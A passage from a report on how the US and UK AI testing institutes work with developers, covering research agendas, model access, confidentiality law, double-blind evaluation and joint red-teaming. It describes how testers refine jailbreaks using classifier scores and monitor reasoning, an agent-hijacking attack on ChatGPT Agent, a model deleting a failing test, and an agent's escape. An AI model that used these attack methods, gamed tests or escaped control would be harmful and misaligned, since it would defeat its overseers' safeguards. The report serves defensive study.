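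No single developer or agency is likely to have all that expertise, so it makes sense to discuss methods in a consortium. Its membership is too wide for discussing the most dangerous details, and clause 4.6 already excludes sensitive results on particular models. The group will probably be most useful for agreeing on what makes good tests, while the center and the developers run the most sensitive versions of those tests elsewhere.

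### What Google DeepMind and UK AISI agreed to study

UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced their research partnership on December 11, 2025. The UK government's wider memorandum with the company describes the joint research only in broad terms. The two partners listed more specific topics in their own announcements, but the lists differ.

*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named three research areas for Google DeepMind's partnership with the institute. One is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. For example, if a model asked to fix software writes that it will delete the failing test instead, a monitor can flag this. Google DeepMind had already worked on chain-of-thought monitoring with UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

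Another research topic is the social and emotional effect of AI. Isaac and Larter use the term "socioaffective misalignment" for a model that follows its instructions but still harms people's wellbeing. For example, a companion chatbot could be warm and attentive, as its developer instructed, and still leave a lonely user with less reason to call a friend.

The remaining area is AI's effect on the economy. The partners plan to simulate real-world tasks, have experts check and score them, and then sort them by features such as complexity and how well they represent actual work. Accountants, for instance, match receipts to payments and also decide whether a client's explanation is believable. The future of their job probably depends on whether models can do both tasks or only the first.

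The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only chain-of-thought monitoring and economic activity. It calls these "initial" areas and uses the word "include", so the announcements don't strictly contradict each other. UK AISI may have left out social and emotional effects because it had moved away from societal issues, though it still studies how AI influences people, which weakens that explanation. Or the institute may have committed to two topics at the start while Google DeepMind hoped to begin all three.

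The US center has announced only broad purposes for its research with the large developers. It has been more specific about a smaller collaboration with OpenMined, which makes software for analyzing data without the owner handing it over. According to NIST, the two will study how to run evaluations that protect both the developer's secrets and the data owner's.

### The US and British agendas compared

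UK AISI published its research agenda on May 6, 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). UKAuthority reported that its topics include cyber and criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, with growing emphasis on safeguards, alignment and control. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists similar topics for the institute's first two years of testing, plus biology and chemistry. In the table, "US agenda" refers to the center's mandate, the Action Plan's tasks for NIST and the consortium's program.

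| Topic | US agenda | UK agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other cyber misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Methods of evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Economic effects | Yes, mainly productivity and adoption | Yes, including the labor market |
| Loss of control and misaligned AI | Not named in the center's mandate; DARPA leads a program that includes control | Yes |
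| Influence on people, including social and emotional effects | Only foreign influence through adversaries' models | Yes |
| Criminal misuse | Only forensic science, including deepfakes | Yes |
| Bias and misinformation | Mainly in models for intelligence analysts | No longer a focus since February 2025 |
| Capabilities and security flaws of adversaries' models | Yes | Not listed |
| Adoption of the country's own AI | Yes | Not listed for UK AISI |

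An institute may be working on topics it doesn't list. The AI Security Institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and NIST gives the complete list of consortium activities only to members.

### Whether developers can propose or veto topics

Developers can propose topics, but American procedures give them no special right to do so. Organizations applying to join the consortium must describe their role, their expertise and what they will contribute, but NIST doesn't ask them to suggest research questions. Members can try to influence the evaluation methods group, which is supposed to draw on their views. Companies can also answer NIST's public requests for information. The center received about 400 responses to a request on the security of AI agents, but NIST had chosen the subject and written the questions.

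Google seems to have had more influence in Britain. Isaac and Larter describe the joint topics as areas where the company's expertise and years of research can help, and they link two of the three to its earlier work. This suggests that the partners started from what the company was already good at, though it doesn't prove that Google proposed the topics, since UK AISI had its own interest in monitoring and in the economy. Choosing joint research this way is efficient, but it could steer a small institute away from questions that a company has neglected because the answers might be embarrassing.

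None of the published documents gives a developer a formal veto over research topics. The full texts of the US center's agreements with developers aren't public, so they could contain one, but a company hardly needs it. If the company refuses to provide the model or data a study requires, the study may be impossible. Suppose UK AISI wanted to know whether heavy users of a chatbot become more isolated over a year. Without the company's help, it could recruit volunteers to keep diaries, but its sample would be smaller and less reliable than the one the company already has.

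Companies that keep their models closed, including most of the leading American developers, have more say over what governments study than companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once the weights are public, anyone can download and run the model. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and the US center later published an assessment of it. The center did not need Z.ai's cooperation to do this.

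### The dispute over what the US agenda leaves out

Critics of the 2025 changes argue that more than the name changed. In a July opinion article for the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition. A month earlier, Carvao had made the milder claim that the administration was still committed to standards but had moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". The milder claim fits the center's testing better, but the July description fits the consortium, where NIST removed fairness, responsible AI and socio-technical methods from the expertise it asks for.

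Supporters answer that the most important work has survived. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the center's core mission under a new name and credited support from both parties. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the plan's section on national security evaluations but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

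One argument for the narrower agenda is that it will last longer. Politicians of both parties want to know whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, but they disagree about what counts as bias. The center's survival was in doubt in February 2025, when Fortune reported that it might be gutted. Four months later it had a new name and a mandate that the administration was willing to defend, and the mandate stayed almost the same when the center was renamed again. Dropping the most disputed topics probably helped the center survive, though it might have survived with a broader agenda too, since Lutnick had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing.

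Ease of measurement, the other argument for focusing on security risks, doesn't explain why biosecurity stayed on the agenda and fairness left. Hacking is relatively easy to measure, because a model either gets into the practice network or it doesn't. But nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a beginner release a real pathogen, so evaluators have to rely on safer substitutes and argue about what the results mean. Some kinds of bias are easier to measure than that. A tester can send a model 10,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the model prefers one group, though people will disagree about what to do with the result. The severity of the possible harm is a better reason for the difference, and politics is probably another.

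The most serious gap in the center's mandate is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* treats this as a risk alongside misuse. The institute also funds outside research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them, according to its *Our priority research areas*.

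Much of the US government's work on the subject has moved to other agencies. DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which appears to be the program the White House asked for in the Action Plan. Its planners set out 15 research challenges in three areas, including interpretability and control, and university-led teams will propose projects, according to NSF. Universities are a good place for this kind of basic research. But the center is the office with agreements to test unreleased models, so it and AI Forge will need to work closely together if AI Forge's methods are to be used on those models.

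The center could also take up loss of control on its own initiative. After the OpenAI agent's escape and its attack on Hugging Face, it is hard to deny that loss of control is a demonstrable risk, and the words "such as" in the center's mandate would let it add the topic without waiting for a new mandate.

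## What developers and institutes share, and what they withhold

A tester who has read OpenAI's internal safety policies can learn very different things from attacking a model than a tester with an ordinary ChatGPT account. The most detailed public accounts of the access government testers get are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on September 12, 2025. They describe the companies' work with UK AISI and the US center, then called CAISI. Both companies had an interest in making the cooperation look good, but their accounts are specific about access, and UK AISI welcomed them in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

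### Levels of access

The table runs roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest.

| Access | What a tester can learn | Who has reported granting it |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the whole system holds up against an ordinary customer | Open to anyone |
| A model or product before release | Which weaknesses the developer can still fix before launch | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| A system with some protections switched off | How well each layer of protection works by itself | Anthropic, OpenAI |
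| Helpful-only models | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Prototypes of safeguards | Whether a new filter works before customers depend on it | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Classifier scores | How close a failed attack came to succeeding | Anthropic |
| The reasoning of monitoring models | Why a monitor let a request through | OpenAI |
| Internal policies and safeguard documents | What the developer is trying to block, and how | Anthropic, OpenAI |

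The public product is the most realistic target, because testers face every refusal, filter and account ban that a criminal would. It is also the slowest to learn from, because a failed attack usually produces the same refusal whether it nearly worked or was never close.

NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement* is a published template for fairly shallow access. Under it, a developer keeps its chatbot on its own servers and gives NIST login credentials and some connecting software, but no administrator rights. The chatbot must start every session in the same state and can't learn from one user's conversation before talking to the next. Otherwise, later testers might be examining a different system from earlier ones.

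Early access gives testers time to understand how a product works. The US center received ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software for its user, before its public release. According to OpenAI, this helped the center's team learn the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version.

Switching off protections saves testers a great deal of work. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 95% of the answers that remain, only one request in 200 gets a harmful answer. Testers attacking the complete system would have little idea which layer had stopped the other 199. With the filter off, one request in ten succeeds, so they can study the model's refusals directly. OpenAI let UK AISI test parts of its system this way. It also disabled the account bans that would have kept interrupting the tests.

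UK AISI still had this kind of access in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute as a trusted testing partner that can turn off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. The institute had turned them off to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This arrangement makes the institute responsible for containing the models it tests. It failed to do so that month, when some agents took harmful action on the open internet.

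Anthropic provided versions of its models with no safeguards, full safeguards and levels in between, so testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then adapt it to more protected ones. Testers can also compare a jailbreak's results with the answers of a helpful-only model. For example, a request written in cipher might get past a filter but produce a recipe full of mistakes. If the helpful-only model gives a correct recipe for the same request, the testers know that the cipher has damaged the answer and that the attack is less dangerous than it looked.

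Anthropic gave government testers classifier scores as they worked, which makes it quicker to improve an attack. This kind of classifier rates how harmful a conversation seems and blocks it above a threshold, say 0.50. A tester who sees only "blocked" can't tell a prompt that scored 0.98 from one that scored 0.53. With the scores, the tester can change one phrase at a time and see how much each change helps. If the score falls from 0.98 to 0.81 to 0.53, the tester can expect the next change or two to get through.

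OpenAI gave UK AISI the chain of thought of its internal monitoring models, which may be even more useful than scores. A tester can see from a score that new wording helped, but may also see why from the monitor's written reasoning. If the monitor writes that a request is acceptable because the user seems to work for a vaccine company, the tester knows which lie to develop.

Testers also need to know what counts as a failure. Explaining how to store a vaccine is acceptable, but whether a model should explain how to grow a virus in bulk depends on the developer's policy. OpenAI gave testers its internal guidance on biological misuse. Anthropic gave them specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. It also shared details of its safeguards' design and their known weaknesses, so testers could look for new ones.

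The companies also gave the institutes a lot of their engineers' time. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI's about once a week from May to August 2025 and built special versions of the system for them to test. Anthropic kept daily contact during critical phases. Talking to engineers may save testers days of work, for example when a filter behaves strangely and an engineer can quickly explain why.

Real attackers don't have this much access, so a successful attack by a well-informed tester doesn't show that a criminal could soon do the same. OpenAI has noted that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder to find from outside. But a criminal can spend a year on the problem and share methods with others, while a government team may have a few weeks. Inside knowledge partly makes up for the team's disadvantage. The sensible course is to use deep access to find weaknesses, then try the resulting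 attacks on the ordinary product to see how serious they are.

The public record is much thinner for some partners than for others. OpenAI's long list covers what it gave UK AISI, but for the US center OpenAI mentions only early access to ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic mostly writes about "government red-teamers" without distinguishing the two institutes. NIST has reported that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards, but has not named them. The public record therefore does not establish that the US center gets classifier scores or internal policies from every company that has signed an agreement.

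### Weights, training data and user data

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported giving an institute its model weights or its full training data. The CyberScoop article *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* appears to contradict this, as it listed "training data" among what the companies had opened to government researchers.

That is probably a mistake, because CyberScoop was summarizing the two companies' announcements, and neither mentions access to training data. Anthropic refers to "real-time safeguards data", but it means the classifier scores. OpenAI mentions training only as a way it improved its own classifiers after UK AISI found problems. CyberScoop also got another detail wrong. It reported that OpenAI's engineers at first thought two security flaws were impossible to exploit, but OpenAI attributed that view to the US center's team.

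Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Isaac and Larter wrote that the company would share "proprietary models, data and ideas" with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI described the sharing as mutual. Neither organization specified the kind of data. Given the research topics they chose, it could be logs of models' reasoning or figures on how people use Gemini at work. It could also include some training data, but the quoted phrase is too vague to be evidence of that.

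Without the weights, testers can't easily retrain a model to see how little effort it takes to remove its refusals, or examine its internal workings for signs that it is hiding something. They also have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the developer will release. Without the training data, they can't search it for their own test questions or check whether the developer really removed papers on dangerous viruses.

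Developers have a strong reason to keep the weights to themselves, though. A company can't recall a copied file the way it can cancel a login, and anyone who stole the file could run the model without filters for good. An institute that held the weights of several leading models would also become a prime target for foreign spies. For most capability tests, a helpful-only model on the developer's servers is good enough, so the extra risk would be hard to justify. But research on models' internal workings needs much closer access, and institutes that want to do it on the best closed models will have to reach an arrangement with the companies.

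### What the institutes keep from developers

The institutes send developers reports of weaknesses, test results and general advice. Anthropic, for instance, says the two governments helped it judge how much evidence it needs for its claims about risk and how quickly it could respond to an attack. But the institutes have good reason to withhold some information.

Some of what the institutes withhold is classified. Government testers can build national security information into their tests, as the AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024, and the questions may then be as sensitive as the information behind them. Suppose a weapons laboratory knows that amateurs nearly always fail at one purification step. If it writes twenty questions about that step, anyone who reads the test will learn which step matters. Company engineers without a security clearance can't legally see such questions, so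 the institute may be able to give them only a score or a general warning. This frustrates the engineers, who could fix the model more easily if they had examples of what it got wrong.

Ordinary test questions can also lose their value if a developer sees them. For example, a model might be able to answer 60% of a 100-question test without having seen any of it. If 20 of the questions are in its training data and it has memorized the answers, it will get those 20 right and about 48 of the other 80, for a score of 68. Nobody could tell from the score alone that memorization added eight points. This could happen without any cheating, through an engineer's carelessness or the automatic collection of web pages.

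NIST designed its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform, launched in July 2026, to prevent this. The program separates the organizations that provide data from those that provide models (NIST, 2026). A hospital, for example, could submit medical images that nobody else can access, together with a task such as finding tumors. A developer could then submit a model. NIST would run the model on the hidden images and publish its name and score, with a measure of uncertainty. The hospital would learn which models do well on its own kind of data without organizing a test, and the developer would get a fair comparison with its rivals.

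The platform is still very small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, although NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. The first three cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. None measures a dangerous capability. But NIST also wants the platform to handle data that its owners don't want distributed publicly, and the same design would suit a secret test of a model's hacking or biology skills.

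NIST treats everything that participants submit as controlled unclassified information (CUI), a federal category for sensitive but unclassified material. However, its overview lists security good enough for operational CUI as a feature of the finished platform, so a data owner with very sensitive material might reasonably wait until then.

Hiding the questions also doesn't prevent a developer from getting an inflated score by chance. If a company submitted 20 equally good versions of a model to a 100-question test, and each had a true success rate of 60%, the best score would be about 69%. (The standard error is about 4.9 points, and the highest of 20 independent results is typically about 1.9 standard errors above the average.) NIST could address this by limiting submissions or publishing every score.

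### Legal limits on disclosure

The consortium's contract covers proprietary information, which is confidential scientific, business or financial information that a company developed at its own expense and marks as proprietary. Under clauses 4.1 and 4.2, members should disclose it only when the research requires it and must mark it, and it may not be shared with other members. If a startup gives NIST the marked design of a new filter, a NIST statistician can use it in the research but can't show it to a rival in the same working group. If an engineer describes the same design aloud at a group meeting, the rivals hear it too, and it may be hard to claim protection for the unmarked information afterwards.

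Because the contract is a CRADA, federal law (15 U.S.C. 3710a) also bars NIST from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner. The law also lets a laboratory protect results of the joint research from disclosure for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner.

The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request records from any federal agency, but its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to prove substantial harm to its business. The Trade Secrets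 Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal such information without authorization.

These rules may protect a developer with an MOU less well than a consortium member. Suppose the US center runs 1,000 attacks on an unreleased model and records which ones succeed. The center produced that record itself, so it isn't obvious that the government "obtained" it from the company, as the fourth exemption requires. A CRADA would allow up to five years of protection for such results, but an MOU that isn't also a CRADA would not. The center might still withhold the record on other grounds, such as that it is classified or would reveal the company's own secrets. This gap may be one reason a developer would want a firmer agreement. The 2026 agreements could have closed it, but their exact legal form is unclear.

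Under the ARIA template, NIST must delete the developer's proprietary software and data within 60 days of the project's end, though it may keep one secure copy to prove it complied. The chatbot's replies don't count as proprietary. The agreement also preserves whistleblower rights, so a federal employee can still report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general, or take information to Congress. Federal law protects such reports regardless of the agreement. If a company insisted on releasing a model that the US center's staff thought could help kill people, they would have some lawful way to report it despite a promise of confidentiality.

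In Britain, the main published limit concerns personal data. DSIT and Google committed to follow UK data protection law for everything they share, and they require a separate agreement before sharing any personal data. Removing users' names often isn't enough under that law. If a woman asks Gemini about a rare illness and mentions the village where she teaches, her neighbors could probably identify her from the conversation. The law also gives health information extra protection. These rules are one more reason to expect that UK AISI will often receive summary figures on how people use a model rather than their conversations.

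### The TRAINS Taskforce and classified testing

A model that a company lends to the US center may also reach other parts of the government, mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the center set up in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the National Security Agency, ten Department of Energy national laboratories, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and the National Institutes of Health.

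By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They work together to develop tests, red-team AI models and assess risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each agency contributes its own specialists and equipment, so the center doesn't have to hire its own experts in fields such as nuclear physics.

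For example, a developer might lend the center a helpful-only model six weeks before launch, and the center's staff would try it on unclassified hacking tasks. Physicists at a national laboratory would then ask it classified questions about weapon design on a network with no internet connection, and discuss the results with other members of the taskforce. The center would tell the developer whatever it lawfully could, which may be only that the model should refuse more questions on a certain subject.

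Classified testing raises the question of whether developers give the government their model weights. A network cut off from the internet can't reach a company's ordinary servers, so somebody has to install the model inside it. The developer or a cloud company could do this on equipment it controls, and the testers would still only send questions and read answers. Or the government could receive the weights and run the model itself. NIST announced that the 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments" but didn't explain which arrangement it uses, so the government may hold some weights.

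Developers might also worry about what else the agencies will do with the results. A model that is very good at breaking into networks threatens the National Security Agency's own systems, but it could also help the agency spy. Anthropic has particular reason to care because it has fought with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon belongs to the taskforce. Developers might be more willing to share their best models if the agencies clearly promised to use the results only to assess and reduce risks, but NIST's public descriptions of the taskforce and the agreements contain no such promise.

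UK AISI also passes on its findings, which feed into its work with national security partners and other countries, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In April 2024, UK AISI announced that it had signed an agreement with its American counterpart that included sharing access to models. A developer that deals with one government therefore has reason to ask in advance what the other will see.

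### Testing without disclosure

Testing a company's model on an institute's secret questions normally requires one side to take a risk. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company could read the questions, and the ARIA template allows the developer to record the conversations. If the company sends the model to the institute, the institute could lose or leak it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that companies have usually dealt with this through contracts and promises not to keep logs.

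The US center is looking for a technical solution with OpenMined. They signed a CRADA in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), and plan to run confidential tests with PySyft, OpenMined's main software. NIST expects the research to help with voluntary standards, including ways to measure how much AI raises workers' productivity. That is a sensible use, because the best evidence on productivity is often in files that companies don't want to share.

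NIST has announced only the aims of this work, but OpenMined had already tried the approach with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Suppose an institute has five secret questions about a toxin and a developer has an unreleased model. Following the procedure that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe, they would proceed as follows:

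1. Each side puts its real material on its own server and prepares a harmless imitation. The institute might write five questions about baking, and the developer might supply a small public model.
2. A researcher uses the imitations to write a short program. It puts each question to the model, compares the answer with the answer key and prints the number of correct answers.
3. Both sides read the program. They also check that the enclave is running exactly the software they agreed on. The chip helps by signing a digital fingerprint of each layer of software, which an outside service verifies. If everything is in order, both sides approve the test.
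4. The real questions and the real model travel to the enclave in encrypted form. The program runs and prints "3 out of 5".
5. The enclave sends the result to the people whom both sides have authorized to see it, then deletes everything and shuts down.

This arrangement hides the model from the institute and the questions from the developer, but the protection depends on people reading the program carefully. If the program also printed the model's answers and the developer received them, the developer could probably work out the questions.

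The 2024 trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the sensitive material. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial involved little data and nothing that needed protection, so a real test with lawyers and security staff would surely take much longer.

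Trask and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Large models need many chips, and an attacker might learn something from the timing of the signals between them. Both sides also had to trust Nvidia and Microsoft, which ran the services that verified the enclave.

By August 2026 the method had worked on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that studies how to audit AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested the model with unreleased prompts. AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's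 responses.

This is an advance on GPT-2 and five rows of data, although Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models. The test also ran on Google's cloud. In principle, the enclave should hide its contents even from the cloud's owner, but evaluators have more reason than usual to check it carefully when the company they are testing owns the computers.

Isaac and colleagues think the method is especially useful for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators. It should suit any fixed test with secret questions, and it could eventually let an agency test a model without showing the developer the questions or obtaining the model's weights. It is much less suitable for improving safeguards, because a developer needs to read a prompt that gets past a filter in order to fix the filter.

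## Joint testing of safeguards and AI agents

Joint testing of safeguards works best as a cycle. Testers attack a system and show the company which attacks succeeded, the company changes the system, and the testers attack again. OpenAI and Anthropic described three collaborations of this kind in September 2025.

### The US center's tests of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on July 17, 2025. The product can access websites and a user's files, which makes it an obvious target for agent hijacking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that several cybersecurity organizations and OpenAI's own staff attacked it with planted instructions before the launch.

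The US center also looked for security flaws in the product that July. It had spent more than a year measuring what OpenAI's models could do, but testing an agent's security was new to the partnership. The center's team, which included specialists in both traditional cybersecurity and AI agent security, found two new vulnerabilities in the released version, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

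At first the team thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It later found that it could bypass those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. For example, if someone had logged in to their email and an online shop so that the agent could return a pair of shoes, the attacker might have been able to use both accounts.

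A 50% success rate is high for this kind of attack. If an attacker tried it on ten people and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 99.9%. OpenAI didn't report how many trials the 50% figure comes from, so it may be a rough estimate.

The center reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI didn't describe the change or say whether the center attacked the repaired product. An engineer can sometimes correct an ordinary software flaw that quickly with a few lines of code, but teaching a model to ignore planted instructions takes much longer. In one of OpenAI's tests before launch, the model resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and give away sensitive data, though that test left out the product's other protections. The repair probably removed the software flaws that made this attack so serious, while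 hijacking itself remained a problem.

The team's mix of skills seems to have mattered, because a software specialist working alone might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a specialist in hijacking might never have looked for them. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

### UK AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence of this but, as a precaution, added the safeguards its rules require at that level. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

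UK AISI's testers, who included biosecurity specialists, looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus would need help with dozens of problems, so a jailbreak that worked on only one request would be of little use.

The two teams met about weekly and worked in rounds. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. Over the period UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to three kinds of repair:

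- **Engineering.** OpenAI changed the product itself. Some of its settings had let harmful material enter or leave without setting off any moderation.
- **Enforcement.** OpenAI corrected the way its systems put its usage policies into effect.
- **Training.** OpenAI gave some of its classifiers more training on the kinds of material they had handled badly.

The faulty settings show why it helps to test a whole product as well as its parts. Even a filter that catches 99% of the harmful text it receives can't catch text that never reaches it.

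OpenAI also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. Reusing the set is a good way to check that old attacks don't start working again. But a monitor can learn to recognize the attacks it was trained on and still miss others, so a high score on that set is weak evidence that it will catch new attacks. OpenAI dealt with this problem in later tests of its models' refusals. In the tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an automated attacker that the company hadn't used to produce training data.

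According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the complete system substantially stronger by the end of the work. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off a large number of warnings. OpenAI argues that a criminal would probably also attract attention and eventually lose the account. That is plausible for one person with one account, but less reassuring if a group spreads its attempts over many accounts or if someone buys a finished jailbreak, because the seller would already have set off most of the warnings while developing it.

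### Successive versions of Anthropic's filters

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. They began with early versions, tested the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and kept finding weaknesses after release.

Anthropic patched an early filter that hidden instructions had misled, and improved its filters' ability to recognize harmful requests that testers had disguised. It also made targeted changes to its filtering after some attacks exploited weaknesses specific to its defenses.

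One universal jailbreak, which hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's usual detection methods, led to a much bigger change. The company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that method. The new safeguards could have weaknesses of their own, so the institutes needed repeated access to new versions to test them again from the beginning.

The testers built an automated system that starts with a weak attack and gradually improves it. When Anthropic published its account, the system had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to strengthen its defenses.

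Anthropic gave fewer details than OpenAI. It didn't say how many weaknesses the testers reported, how long the repairs took or which institute found what, so readers can't tell from its account whether the US center or UK AISI contributed more.

### How strong the evidence is

NIST and UK AISI have both confirmed that the work took place. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes "concrete security improvements" to research and evaluations that CAISI completed in partnership with UK AISI. UK AISI also called the collaboration successful. But both referred readers to the companies' posts for details, so their statements add little independent evidence about how much the products improved.

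The companies also chose which examples to describe, and nearly all of the examples end with a repair. Announcing a weakness that Anthropic couldn't fix would have been awkward for the company and useful to criminals. OpenAI wrote that some of UK AISI's reports led to each kind of repair, so others may have led to none.

There was also no comparison group. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns. In one round of tests on ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to the technology site VentureBeat. Some of the improvement between May and August must have come from this work and from OpenAI's own engineers. To measure UK AISI's contribution, OpenAI could have kept a copy of its May safeguards, repaired it without the institute's findings,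 and asked a new team to attack both versions in August. That would have been expensive, but recording who first reported each flaw would be easy and also informative.

The evidence about individual flaws is better. OpenAI's staff and several outside organizations had tested ChatGPT Agent by attacking it before its launch, but the US center still found two vulnerabilities in the released product. Without the center, someone else, possibly a criminal, might have found them later. The results of the biological work are harder to interpret because UK AISI had far more access than a real attacker, and its reports don't show how many of the weaknesses an outsider would have found.

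### Continuing work compared with a single test

Both companies claim that ongoing testing finds more than a single test before release. Anthropic argues that testers who stay with a system get to know it well and can find more complex weaknesses. The ChatGPT Agent case fits this explanation. If the center's team had had to report the two flaws on the day it found them, it might have described them as impossible to exploit. A single test also usually ends before the testers can check whether a fix works.

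Before releasing Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic gave UK AISI the launch version of the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping hackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes the institute's interim findings. Within a few hours, UK AISI had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the jailbroken model would sometimes carry out several steps of a malicious task. When Anthropic released the model, UK AISI was still modifying the jailbreak and had not yet made the model complete long tasks reliably. A one-day test would have missed the progress on longer tasks, and even a test that stopped at release would have left open the most important question, whether the jailbreak could be developed far enough to carry out a whole attack.

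None of these cases compares two ways of using the same amount of testing time. Testers will probably find more in four months than in one week simply because they put in more hours. A fair experiment would give one team 400 hours in the month before a release and a similar team 400 hours spread over a year, then compare the serious flaws each team found. Neither company has reported an experiment like this.

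Familiarity also has disadvantages. Testers who talk to a company's engineers every day may start to share their assumptions and may find it harder to write a damning report about people they like. A newcomer might try something that both groups had dismissed. Anthropic seems to recognize the value of new testers, since it also pays members of the public to report weaknesses and says this produces a wide variety of findings.

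The main advantage of testing before release is that the developer can still delay the launch. The center found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a product that people were already using, and a criminal could have exploited them first. The companies are probably right that ongoing work is better for finding and repairing complicated flaws, though they haven't shown that it finds more flaws per hour. It would be a poor replacement for a test with a deadline, because someone has to decide before release whether a model is safe enough.

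### Joint testing in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) extended this work in 2026. In February it published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which private testers then tried on Anthropic's new safeguards. In May it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing, and in July it described how a team was attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally.

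Anthropic's system card lets readers compare UK AISI's early results on Fable 5 with those of other testers. Some of those testers worked mostly or entirely on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards. The table marks them with an asterisk.

| Testers | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
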